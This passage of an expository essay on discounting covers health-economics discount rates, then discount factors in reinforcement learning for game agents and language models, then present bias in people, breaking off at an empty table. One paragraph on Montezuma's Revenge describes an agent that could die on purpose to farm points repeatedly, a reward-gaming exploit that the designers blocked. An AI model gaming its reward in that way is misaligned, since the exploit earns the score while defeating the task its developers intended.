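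| After 50 years | £1,791 | £3,770 | £10,000 |

Each year of delay multiplies the cost per life-year by (1 + health rate) / (1 + cost rate), which is below 1 whenever health has the lower rate. The agency is indifferent to when the programme starts only if the two rates are equal. Keeler and Cretin took this as a reason to discount health and money at the same rate.

### If a life-year becomes more valuable

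An earlier, simpler argument for equal rates is that if a life-year is always worth the same amount of money, the agency can convert health into money and discount everything together. Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, accept that health valued in money should be discounted at the same rate as costs. But they point out that the value of a life-year may rise over time, for instance because richer people are willing to pay more for health. An agency that counts life-years instead of pounds can allow for this by discounting health at a lower rate.

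Suppose a life-year is worth £20,000 today and its value rises by just under 2% a year. In twenty years it will be worth £29,547, and discounting that at 3.5% gives £14,849. The agency gets the same result if it keeps the value at £20,000 and discounts the life-year at 1.5%, because the lower rate already accounts for the rise in value.

Gravelle and Smith also argue that the postponement paradox has no bearing on the choice of rate. The example partly supports them. A lower cost per life-year does not always mean a better programme, because the benefit may be shrinking along with the cost. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, therefore put the life-years and the cost in the same unit and subtract the cost. The next table shows this calculation for the £1 million programme, with a life-year worth £20,000 today. The figures are present values in thousands of pounds.

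| Start | Health at 0% | Health at 1.5% | Health at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 7 years | 1,214 | 1,016 | 786 |
| After 20 years | 1,497 | 982 | 503 |
| After 100 years | 1,968 | 419 | 32 |

With health discounted at 1.5%, the best starting date is year 7, and waiting until then gains only £16,000. Delay eventually does harm because the benefit shrinks by 1.5% a year while each further year of waiting saves less cost. Fleurbaey and Zuber show more generally that if both rates are positive and health has the lower one, endless delay cannot be best, though some delay can be. If a life-year were worth only £10,000 today, so that the programme barely paid for itself, the best date would be year 43. If it were worth more than about £22,900, the agency should start at once.

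This answer works only if the agency raises the amount it will pay for a life-year as the value of health rises. By year 7 a life-year is worth just over £22,900, and an agency that uses this figure starts as planned. An agency that discounts health at the lower rate but still uses £20,000 faces the same calculation in year 7 as in year 0, so it postpones for another seven years and can go on postponing forever.

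With health discounted at 0%, the programme's value keeps rising towards £2 million the longer it is postponed, so there is no best date to start. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept this and deny that it is paradoxical, since undiscounted health is worth as much later and the cost really does shrink. They add that delays would not continue indefinitely in practice, because postponing more and more programmes would make people alive today worse off compared with later generations and give their health more priority. The discount rate on future health would then rise until further delay no longer added value. This is plausible for a whole health service, but postponing a single £1 million programme would hardly change anyone's priority. The argument also assumes that the agency revises its rates, so it does not apply to one that fixes the health rate at zero.

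### Investing the money in the meantime

In a stronger version of the paradox, the agency invests the £1 million at 3.5% and spends the proceeds on the same treatment later. After twenty years it has £1.99 million, enough to save 199 life-years. With health discounted at 1.5%, those count as 148 life-years today, and the 558 it could save after fifty years count as 265. This discounted total rises without limit the longer the agency waits, so a positive discount rate for health is no longer enough to prevent delay. Fleurbaey and Zuber's calculation does not cover this version because it keeps the cost and the life-years the same at every date.

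Greaves, in *Discounting future health*, replies that the argument relies on an unlikely kind of treatment, one that is good enough value to fund today but that patients in twenty years will go without unless somebody saves up for them now. If people are richer in twenty years, their health service should be willing to pay more per QALY than today's. It would then fund the treatment anyway, and the saved money would buy something less cost-effective.

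Suppose the health service will pay at most £20,000 per life-year today. In Greaves's idealized case, this threshold rises as fast as the invested money. In twenty years it is £39,796, so the £1.99 million buys 50 extra life-years instead of 199. Spending the £1 million now saves 100 life-years, so the agency should start the programme now.

The reply is weaker if the threshold rises more slowly. If it rises by 2% a year, the invested money buys 67 life-years after twenty years and more than 100 from year 48 onwards, so an agency that does not discount health should still wait. An agency that discounts health at 1.5% a year, however, has no reason to wait. The gap between its two discount rates matches the growth of the threshold, so the life-years bought later never count as more than 50.

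Greaves also assumes that future health services set their budgets well and fund the best treatments first. If a service left cheap, effective treatments unfunded for decades, the paradox would return.

Greaves also sees no reason in principle to discount health and money at the same rate. If rice is scarce now but will be plentiful in ten years, while the supply of beans grows slowly, extra rice loses value faster than extra beans. The discount rate for "money" is an average over many such goods, so the rate for health need not match it.

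### Choosing when to start

In practice, a company typically offers a new drug and the agency decides whether to pay for it, seldom when to start. The programme in the example costs £10,000 per life-year, which is below the agency's limit of £20,000, so the agency approves it and has no reason from the calculation to consider waiting until next year.

The starting date can still affect the choice indirectly. Suppose the agency has two proposals that each cost £1 million and save 100 life-years, but one needs five years of preparation before any spending. If the agency discounts costs but not life-years, the slower proposal costs £8,420 per life-year and the faster one £10,000. The agency would choose the slower one, although both do the same good for the same money. The objection therefore rules out endless delay in most cases, but it doesn't remove the bias towards later programmes.

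Leaving health benefits undiscounted also creates a problem over an infinite horizon, even if programmes can't be postponed. Suppose an agency could eradicate a disease that would otherwise cause the loss of 1,000 life-years every year forever. The undiscounted benefit is infinite, however long eradication takes, so it seems the agency should spend its whole budget on eradication and nothing on current patients.

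Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that the last pound spent on eradication mostly affects how soon it succeeds, and rarely whether it does. If an extra £1 million brought success forward by a month, it would save about 83 life-years. The programme in our example saves 100 life-years for the same money, so the agency should fund that first. For a single yes-or-no decision about eradication, they rely on the planet not lasting forever, which keeps the benefit finite. They concede that no fully satisfactory method exists for an infinite horizon.

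### The rates that countries use

In 2004, England moved to discounting costs and health benefits at the same rate. Greaves reports that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, raised its discount rate for future health from 1.5% to 3.5%, which is also its rate for costs.

In the Netherlands, the National Health Care Institute's *Guideline for economic evaluations in healthcare* (2024) requires discount rates of 3% for costs and 1.5% for health effects. The cost rate is the general Dutch rate for cost-benefit analysis, 2.25%, adjusted upward for market developments. To get the rate for health effects, the institute subtracts the expected growth in the value of health from the cost rate, using the same reasoning as Gravelle and Smith. Estimates of that growth for the Netherlands range from 0.6% to 2.9% a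 year, and the institute chose a figure of 1.5%.

Before 2024, the Netherlands discounted costs at 4% and health benefits at 1.5%. According to ISPOR's *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*, the new cost rate of 3% better reflects economic conditions and fits other Dutch guidelines. The lower rate also gives future costs more weight. A treatment that costs €100,000 at the end of each year for twenty years has a present cost of €1.49 million at 3%, compared with €1.36 million at 4%.

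The change narrowed the gap between the rates and so weakened the incentive to delay. For a programme like the example, waiting twenty years cuts the cost per life-year by 39% under the old Dutch rates and by 25% under the new ones. The institute kept the health rate at 1.5%, but the change altered the implied growth in the value of health, which the institute had calculated by subtraction as 2.5% a year under the old rates.

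Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) cites a 2025 guideline from the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, which replaced a 2012 edition. Belgian discount rates quoted from the 2012 edition may be out of date and need checking against the new one.

Some health statistics use no discount. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the healthy life lost to illness and early death worldwide, at first discounted future years at 3%. Its 2010 edition dropped the discount on the grounds that a healthy year matters equally whenever someone lives it. Fleurbaey and Zuber think zero is better than 3% for this purpose, but they prefer a low positive rate. Under one set of assumptions about how much priority worse-off people deserve, the rate should equal the growth rate of life expectancy. That was about 0.7% a year over the last century, and they expect it to be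 lower in future.

Economists who disagree about whether to discount costs and health benefits at equal rates often disagree about facts and aims. Claxton, Paulden and colleagues (2011), in *Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health‐care technologies*, trace the dispute to whether the aim is to produce as much health as possible or as much value to consumers, whether the health budget is fixed, and how fast the cost-effectiveness threshold and the value of health will grow.

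Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019) assume in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* that the aim is to improve health. A government can move health spending between years by saving or borrowing, which also moves the health that the spending buys. They set the discount rate for health at the government's borrowing rate minus the growth rate of the cost-effectiveness threshold. If the borrowing rate is 3.5%, the discount rate for health is 1.5% when the threshold grows by 2% a year and 3.5% when the threshold is constant.

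Even so, Claxton and colleagues advise against using two rates, because this hides the forecast of the threshold inside the discount rates. They recommend that analysts state the threshold expected in each year, use it to convert that year's costs into the health the money could have produced elsewhere, and discount all the health at one rate. Readers can then see the forecast and test a different one.

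### One prevention programme under two rules

Suppose an agency has £1 million to spend today. A treatment programme would save 100 life-years this year. A prevention programme, such as helping young people stop smoking, would save 200 life-years in thirty years' time.

| Rule | Treatment, cost per life-year | Prevention, life-years after discounting | Prevention, cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
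| England, 3.5% for both | £10,000 | 71 | £14,034 |
| Netherlands, 3% for costs and 1.5% for health | £10,000 | 128 | £7,815 |

Treatment is better under the English rule, and prevention is better under the Dutch one. The agency spends all the money today, so the discount rate on costs has no effect, and the difference comes only from the rate on health. Prevention saves twice as many life-years as treatment, which makes up for a delay of up to 20 years at the English rate of 3.5% and up to 46 years at the Dutch rate of 1.5%.

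The Dutch result depends on how fast the value of health is forecast to grow. At 0.6% a year, the low end of the institute's range, the same subtraction gives a health rate of 2.4%, and the prevention programme counts as 98 life-years, just below the treatment programme. At 2.9% a year, the high end, it counts as 194.

Greaves raises a further problem for prevention. Forecasts usually assume that doctors will treat future patients as they do today, but a better treatment may arrive within thirty years, and preventing the illness would then save less. With a 2% chance each year of a cure that made the programme unnecessary, the expected saving would be 109 life-years before any other discount. Discounting those at 1.5% leaves 70, so treatment would be better under the Dutch rule too. An analyst can include this risk in the forecast or in the discount rate, but should not count it in both.

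## Game-playing and language-model agents trained with discounted rewards

A health agency sets its discount rates to reflect what money and health will be worth later, but people who train software more often try several discount factors and keep the one that produces the best behaviour. One early program, which learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, used two factors at once. In the game, the player explores connected rooms, avoids traps and collects keys.

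### One factor for score and another for novelty

Even a perfect player of Montezuma's Revenge can go hundreds of steps between rewards, so a program that learns only from its score gets very little feedback. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Random network distillation measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed, random settings and turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers by training on screens the program has already seen. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as a reward for novelty. The reward for visiting a room shrinks as the program keeps returning to it.

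The program estimates future score and future novelty separately, then adds the two estimates. This works because the total reward is a sum, and separate estimates let each kind of reward have its own discount factor. In the main experiments the factor was 0.999 for score and 0.99 for novelty, which gives effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight with a factor of 0.999 and 0.7% with a factor of 0.99.

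The two streams also had different horizons. Score counted only until "game over", while novelty kept counting into the next game. A program that dies loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. But if novelty had also stopped at "game over", a program facing a risky jump towards an unexplored room would treat death as the loss of everything it could still discover, and would tend to avoid the jump.

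Counting score past "game over" would have caused a different problem. Suppose a player can earn 100 points at step 50 and needs until step 400 to earn another 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, those two rewards are together worth about 162 points. A player who dies on purpose after the first reward and starts again can earn 100 points every 50 steps forever, which is worth about 1,949. Burda and colleagues stopped counting score at "game over" to prevent this.

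In the two-room example, the reward stream with the slower discount eventually determined the best policy. That does not happen here, because the program restarts both discounts from the current step each time it evaluates a situation, so novelty ten steps ahead has the same weight on step 5,000 as on step 1.

The best discount factor for the novelty reward seemed to depend on whether the program was also rewarded for its score. With only the novelty reward, it explored more rooms at a factor of 0.999 than at 0.99, and one run found 21 rooms (the first level has 24). Burda and colleagues then added a reward for the score, with both factors at 0.99. Raising the score factor to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but also raising the novelty factor to 0.999 made them worse.

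Burda and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possibility is that novelty rewards fade during training, so an estimate that covers the next 1,000 steps relies on rewards that will have shrunk by the time the program reaches them. The evidence is also weak. They report the gain in rooms from novelty alone, but later describe the higher factor's effect as not significant. Their comparison of factors with the score included averaged five runs, and when they repeated the best setting with ten runs, the results were very different.

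The finished program averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning method without the novelty reward. Both programs used a discount factor of 0.999 for the game score, so the gap between them measures the effect of adding the novelty reward, not of using two discount factors. The program still rarely finished the first level, because it seldom found the strategy of saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them on nearer doors that gave points at once.

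Later agents used more than two discount factors. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, learned a family of policies, from very exploratory ones to ones that only pursued score. The policies had different discount factors, and a separate controller learned which policy to use as training went on.

### A long answer and a short one

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many developers now train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model typically receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

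*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses a discount factor, γ, of 1. The total reward is still finite because every answer ends, if only at a length limit. When the only reward comes at the end, the sole effect of a factor below 1 is to make a correct answer worth less the longer it is. An answer of L tokens that is correct with probability p has an expected value of p × γ^L.

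Suppose a model can reason for 10,000 tokens and be right 95% of the time, or for 1,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time.

| Discount factor per token | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99999 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 0.9999 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The long answer is better without a discount or with a discount factor of 0.99999, but the short one is better at 0.9999. The ranking changes at about 0.99995. At 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 tokens, the length of the long answer. Even if the long answer were always right, it would be worth only 0.37, so no gain in accuracy could justify the extra 9,000 tokens.

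If two answers are equally accurate, any discount factor below 1 favours the shorter one. This is the main attraction of discounting for developers, who pay for every token a model writes.

### Discounting only the correct answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a discount could remove unnecessary reasoning without reducing accuracy. Their reward has two streams:

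reward = γ^K × correctness + formatting

Correctness is 1 or 0, and K is the number of reasoning tokens, not counting those in the final answer. The formatting reward, given for labelling the reasoning and the answer as instructed, is not discounted. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the models sometimes left out the required labels or dropped zeros from long numbers.

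The theory behind the method concerns factors near 1. If p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers, the discounted correctness reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the term that contains L shrinks towards zero, so the best policy is the most accurate one and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. They assume a length limit throughout, and they also assume a finite set of policies to show that such a policy exists.

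The factor must be closer to 1 when the extra tokens add less accuracy. For the two answers above, 0.99995 is enough. If the short answer were right 94.9% of the time instead of 60%, the factor would have to be about 0.9999999 for the long answer to have the higher expected discounted reward. Many developers would gladly give up 0.1 percentage points of accuracy to save 9,000 tokens, but the theorem covers only savings that don't reduce accuracy.

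Ayoub and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each scores relative to the group. They adjusted the number of answers where necessary so that the discounted and undiscounted models learned from similar amounts of text. They also limited how much the model could change at a time, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose the ability to reason.

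The table gives some of the results. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Length, no discount | Length, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
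| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Across all the tests, answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most 1.24 points. The largest accuracy gains were on small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two questions.

The researchers tried several discount factors and, for each model and dataset, reported the run with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted run. The results therefore show that a nearly harmless factor existed in each case and that its benefits carried over to new problems, but not that an arbitrary factor would be harmless. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower factors shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. All the average lengths were also below 1,300 tokens, so the study doesn't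 establish what happens with much longer reasoning.

### A guessing game

A discount can also help a model find the best policy without changing which policy is best. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is to guess the middle of the remaining range each time, which takes 4.86 guesses on average and never more than six.

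Liu and colleagues applied the discount to each guess instead of each token. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model learned to halve the range of possible numbers with each guess. With 0.999, it used all ten guesses in the example game they print, one of which repeated an earlier guess. Across the factors they tested, lower ones led to fewer guesses.

Halving the range is optimal at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because no other strategy finds more of the possible numbers by any given guess. It is also one of the best strategies without a discount, since it always succeeds within ten guesses. A lower factor makes the reward favour speed more strongly. At 0.9, success is worth 0.66 on the fifth guess and 0.39 on the tenth. At 0.999, it is worth 0.996 and 0.991, so once a model can win, it gains little reward by learning to win faster.

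A shorter horizon can create the same pressure. A model limited to six guesses, with no discount, must search efficiently to be sure of winning. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers tuned such limits because they used GRPO, which usually gives a whole exchange one undiscounted score. Ayoub and colleagues did use GRPO with a discount, by shrinking the final reward according to the length of the reasoning, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling GRPO incompatible with the incentive that a lower discount factor provides.

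### Tasks that need many turns

On longer tasks, discounting can lead an agent to skip steps it needs. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. The agent has up to 50 turns, and in each it can call the apps and see the results. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it has met every requirement and 0 otherwise. It also earns a smaller reward in any turn that increases the share of requirements met.

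The training method adds two terms to decide how much to reinforce each turn. The first compares the attempt's total undiscounted reward with those of other attempts at the same task. The second adds up the rewards from that turn onwards, with an optional discount, and compares the sum with the average over all turns. If the discount factor is below 1, the method counts the rewards from that turn onwards twice, once with a discount and once without.

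Ma and colleagues compared discount factors of 1 and 0.95 per turn in three training runs for each model size. On the standard test, the discount reduced the share of completed tasks from 71.5% to 68.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 68.2% at 9 billion, and from 78.7% to 65.1% at 35 billion. The 3-point difference for the smallest model is not much larger than the variation between runs. The next table breaks down the results for the two smaller models by difficulty.

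| Model and tasks | Turns, no discount | Turns, 0.95 | Success, no discount | Success, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

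The discounted models took fewer turns at every level of difficulty. The smaller model's success fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns, and hardly changed on easy ones. Ma and colleagues describe both models this way, but the larger one also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks.

They call the cause a length tax. Each extra turn delays all later rewards by one step, which, with a discount factor of 0.95, reduces their contribution to the credit for earlier turns by 5%. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn was wasted or essential. Over 20 turns, the weight of the final reward falls to 0.36, about the same as over 10,000 tokens with a discount factor of 0.9999.

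The undiscounted term cannot correct this when every attempt in a group succeeds, because the attempts then have the same total reward and the term is zero. The discounted term alone determines what is reinforced. In more than 90% of these groups, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, the shortest attempt came first in 5% to 16% of groups.

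A preference for speed may not explain the whole loss. On hard tasks, the 9-billion model trained without a discount looks better even by a discounted measure. If we discount success rates by a factor of 0.95 per turn, using the average number of turns, it scores about 0.041, against 0.030 for the model trained with a discount. This is a rough estimate, because the averages include failed attempts. Perhaps the model learns to hurry on tasks it can already do and then hurries on harder ones too. Another experiment supports this, since discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded still reduced the model's success on hard tasks from 19.4% to 15.4%.

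These results are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, who tuned the discount until it did little harm. Ma and colleagues tested only one value below 1, and its effective horizon of 20 turns was shorter than a typical hard task. A factor of 0.99 or 0.999 might have removed some wasted turns with less harm.

### A discount or a length penalty

Most developers who want shorter answers keep the discount factor at 1 and change the reward. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including giving no reward to answers over a length limit and applying a penalty that grows as an answer runs further past a set length.

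A cutoff sets a finite horizon without a discount. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 10,000-token answer in the earlier example earns nothing, so the short answer is better. With a limit of 12,000, the long answer is better by the full 35 points. Below the limit, using fewer tokens does not increase the reward.

A flat penalty per token is closer to a discount. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty as equivalent, and both methods put accuracy first as the penalty approaches zero and the discount factor approaches one. But a flat penalty also lowers the reward for wrong answers, which a discount leaves at zero. This changes which answers are best on hard questions. The table compares a discount factor of 0.99999 with a penalty of 0.00001 per token, again for answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

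| Chance of being right, short and long | No length control | Discount | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 6% | Long | Long, 0.054 to 0.010 | Short, 0.00 to −0.04 |
| 60% and 95% | Long | Long, 0.86 to 0.59 | Long, 0.85 to 0.59 |
| 95% and 96% | Long | Short, 0.94 to 0.87 | Short, 0.94 to 0.86 |

Under the flat penalty, a model does best to give up quickly on a question it will probably get wrong, but under a discount any chance of success is better than none, however long it takes. A developer can get nearly the same result as a discount by applying the penalty only to correct answers. The expected reward is then p × (1 − cL), where p is the probability of a correct answer, c is the penalty per token and L is the number of tokens.

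The two methods also treat variation in length differently. Suppose a model always answers correctly, and its answers are equally likely to take 1,000 or 19,000 tokens. A flat per-token penalty subtracts the same amount on average as if every answer took 10,000 tokens. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the average reward is 0.53 for the mixture but only 0.37 if every answer takes 10,000 tokens, because each additional token reduces the reward by less as an answer grows. A discount therefore does less to prevent occasional very long answers. A cutoff or a steeply rising penalty is better for preventing them.

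Penalties are also easier to adapt to the question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one method that penalizes long answers less, to allow for difficult questions, and another that adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount that varies with the length of the reasoning. It divides a model's reasoning into segments and estimates the chance of a correct answer after each one. The reward for a segment is the new chance, multiplied by a discount factor, minus the previous chance. The factor falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer, and the final answer earns a separate, undiscounted reward. With a factor of 0.95, the discount reduces a segment's reward by 0.02 if the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and by 0.045 if it rises from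 0.6 to 0.9. The penalty for extra reasoning is therefore smaller while the model is still far from a solution.

Compared with GRPO, this method raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 points on three models and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. Ai and colleagues also changed how they divided credit between tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the discount's effect.

Even a very small discount or penalty can have a large effect in training. With a discount factor of 0.99999 per token, correct answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens are worth 0.990 and 0.980. In a group of these two answers, standard GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which turns the values into +1 and −1. A correct answer and a wrong answer would get the same two scores. On questions a model already answers correctly every time, training can therefore favor shorter answers as strongly as it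 favors correct answers on other questions.

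## Present bias in people

Developers can set a program's discount factor, but researchers have to infer a person's from their choices. Often no single factor fits those choices. For example, someone plans to start a diet next Monday, but when Monday comes, they prefer to start a week later. This is present bias, an extra weight on the present that makes people reverse their earlier plans. Impatience alone, which is a low weight on everything that comes later, doesn't cause these reversals.

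### Impatience without a broken plan

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 a day can have 100 today or 110 tomorrow. She values tomorrow's 110 at 55 today, so she takes the 100. She would turn down anything less than 200 tomorrow. If the choice is between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, she plans to take the 100, and she still takes it when day 30 comes. She is time-consistent because her discount factor is constant, like that of the coffee stall's owner.

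Economists have long assumed that people discount future rewards by a single constant factor. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Paul Samuelson introduced this model in a five-page article in 1937. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but other economists quickly adopted the model because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

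The usual model of present bias adds one number. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the weights on rewards now, one step away, two steps away and so on are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ (delta) is an ordinary discount factor, and β (beta) further discounts everything that isn't immediate. When β = 1, the model is ordinary discounting. In a 2019 working version of *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer credit the formula to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and to David Laibson, whose 1997 article brought it into modern economics.

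A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 is perfectly patient when choosing between two future dates, but values any future reward at 70% of its amount. Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, she values the 110 at 77 and takes the 100. Offered 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, she values them at 70 and 77, so she plans to wait for the 110. When day 30 arrives, the values are 100 and 77, and she takes the 100 instead.

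| Person | Today or tomorrow | Plan for days 30 and 31 | Choice on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0.95, β = 1) | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Impatient (δ = 0.5, β = 1) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present-biased (δ = 1, β = 0.7) | 100 | 110 | 100 |

With these values of β and δ, she breaks her plan whenever the later reward is between 100 and about 143. Above that, she waits for it even on the day.

### Present bias as a mixture of streams

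The quasi-hyperbolic weights are a sum of two ordinary discounted streams. At a delay of k steps, the weight is

β × δᵏ + (1 − β) × 0ᵏ

A discount factor of 0 gives no weight to later rewards, but an immediate reward keeps its full weight because 0⁰ counts as 1. The sum is therefore β + (1 − β) = 1 at k = 0 and βδᵏ at every later step. The person with β = 0.7 behaves as if she put 70% of her weight on the undiscounted total of all rewards and 30% on today's reward alone.

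Mixing more factors gives another well-known curve. Averaging γᵗ evenly over every discount factor from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on form a hyperbola. An average over just ten discount factors comes close to it at short delays. With γ = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the average of γᵗ is 0.3325 at t = 2, compared with 0.3333 for the hyperbola, and 0.087 at t = 10, compared with 0.091. At long delays the average falls much faster than the hyperbola, because almost all of what remains comes from γ = 0.95.

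Any mixture of different discount factors becomes more patient as the delay grows, because the low factors lose their weight first and the high ones make up a growing share of the total. On the hyperbola, moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, but moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its weight by only about 3%.

Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights produce the same reversal at different times. When the smaller reward is t days away, a person with hyperbolic weights compares 100/(1 + t) with 110/(2 + t), and she prefers the later reward when t is more than 9. She therefore plans to wait for the 110 until day 21, when the two values are equal, and prefers the 100 from day 22. A person with quasi-hyperbolic weights changes her mind only on day 30.

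### A calendar or a clock that restarts

A person can combine different discount factors and still follow a plan. The worker with two wages added a stream discounted at 0.9 to an undiscounted one, planned to change jobs in period 9, and did so. The worker kept to the plan because the weights depended on the calendar date. The 0.9 described the currency's loss of value, and by period 9 the currency really had been losing value for nine periods.

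In a second example, Job A pays in restaurant meals and Job B in contributions to a child's education. Neither loses value, but the worker discounts meals by a factor of 0.9 for each period of delay and does not discount the contributions. In period 0 the worker plans, as before, to leave Job A in period 9. But the worker always measures delay from the current period, so in period 9 a meal eaten at once has its full weight again. Job A is still worth 10 against Job B's 4, and the worker now plans to leave in period 18. The move never happens, even though the worker discounts each kind of pay at a constant rate.

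Robert Strotz described the problem in 1956. If the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, only a constant discount factor keeps an agent time-consistent. As time passes, any two future dates get closer, so the agent compares rewards on those dates at shorter and shorter delays. Its ranking is certain to stay the same only if each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, which makes the weight δᵏ for a reward k steps away.

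Strulik and Trimborn (2018), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Can Be Good For Your Health*, complain that later writers sometimes forgot the "if" and concluded that every other way of discounting leads to broken plans. They give a hyperbolic counterexample. A person of age t gives a reward at age τ (tau) the weight

(1 + αt) / (1 + ατ)

where α (alpha) sets how steep the discount is. This is a number that depends only on the reward's date, multiplied by one that depends only on today's. The second number is the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. If the first day counts as age 0 and α is 1, the weights on that day are the hyperbola 1, 1/2, 1/3. The two versions then separate:

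| Weights tied to | Days 30 and 31, seen from day 0 | The same days, seen from day 30 | Plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 1/31 and 1/32 | 1 and 31/32 | 110 | 110 |
| The delay | 1/31 and 1/32 | 1 and 1/2 | 110 | 100 |

Uncertainty about a risk can naturally lead to the calendar version. Suppose the owner of the coffee stall doesn't know the nightly chance of losing the lease and considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. On day 0, the owner's estimate of the chance of still trading on day t is 1/(1 + t). After keeping the lease for thirty nights, the owner has good evidence that the landlord seldom ends leases, and puts the chance of keeping it through the next night at 31/32. The owner discounts hyperbolically but keeps to the plan, because it already allowed for what the owner would learn by keeping the lease.

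Strulik and Trimborn used their weights in a model of a 20-year-old American man who decides over his life how much to spend on health. They compared him with a man who has a constant discount rate, and matched the two so that a steady income over the 55.5 years of remaining life expectancy had the same present value for both. The man with hyperbolic weights lived about four years longer, because his weights give old age a larger share of the total. When they added smoking to the model, the gap grew to about 14 years. These results are model calculations, and they depend on the man never revising his plans. They show that a discount rate that falls with delay doesn't by itself harm health.

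### Naive and sophisticated agents

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), distinguish present-biased people by whether they foresee the reversal. A naive person expects to keep to the plan, while a sophisticated person knows the bias will return and plans around it.

Say a form takes 10 units of effort if someone fills it in on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 15 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, the deadline. On Monday, a naive person with β = 0.7 compares 10 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and plans to do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday she compares 12 with 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 and puts it off again. On Wednesday she compares 15 with 0.7 × 20 = 14 and puts it off once more, so she does it on Thursday, when it takes 20 units of effort.

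A sophisticated person with the same β works backwards. She knows that on Wednesday she would wait until Thursday, so on Tuesday she compares 12 now with 0.7 × 20 = 14 for Thursday. Since 12 is smaller, she does it on Tuesday.

| Person | Plan on Monday | Day of the work | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
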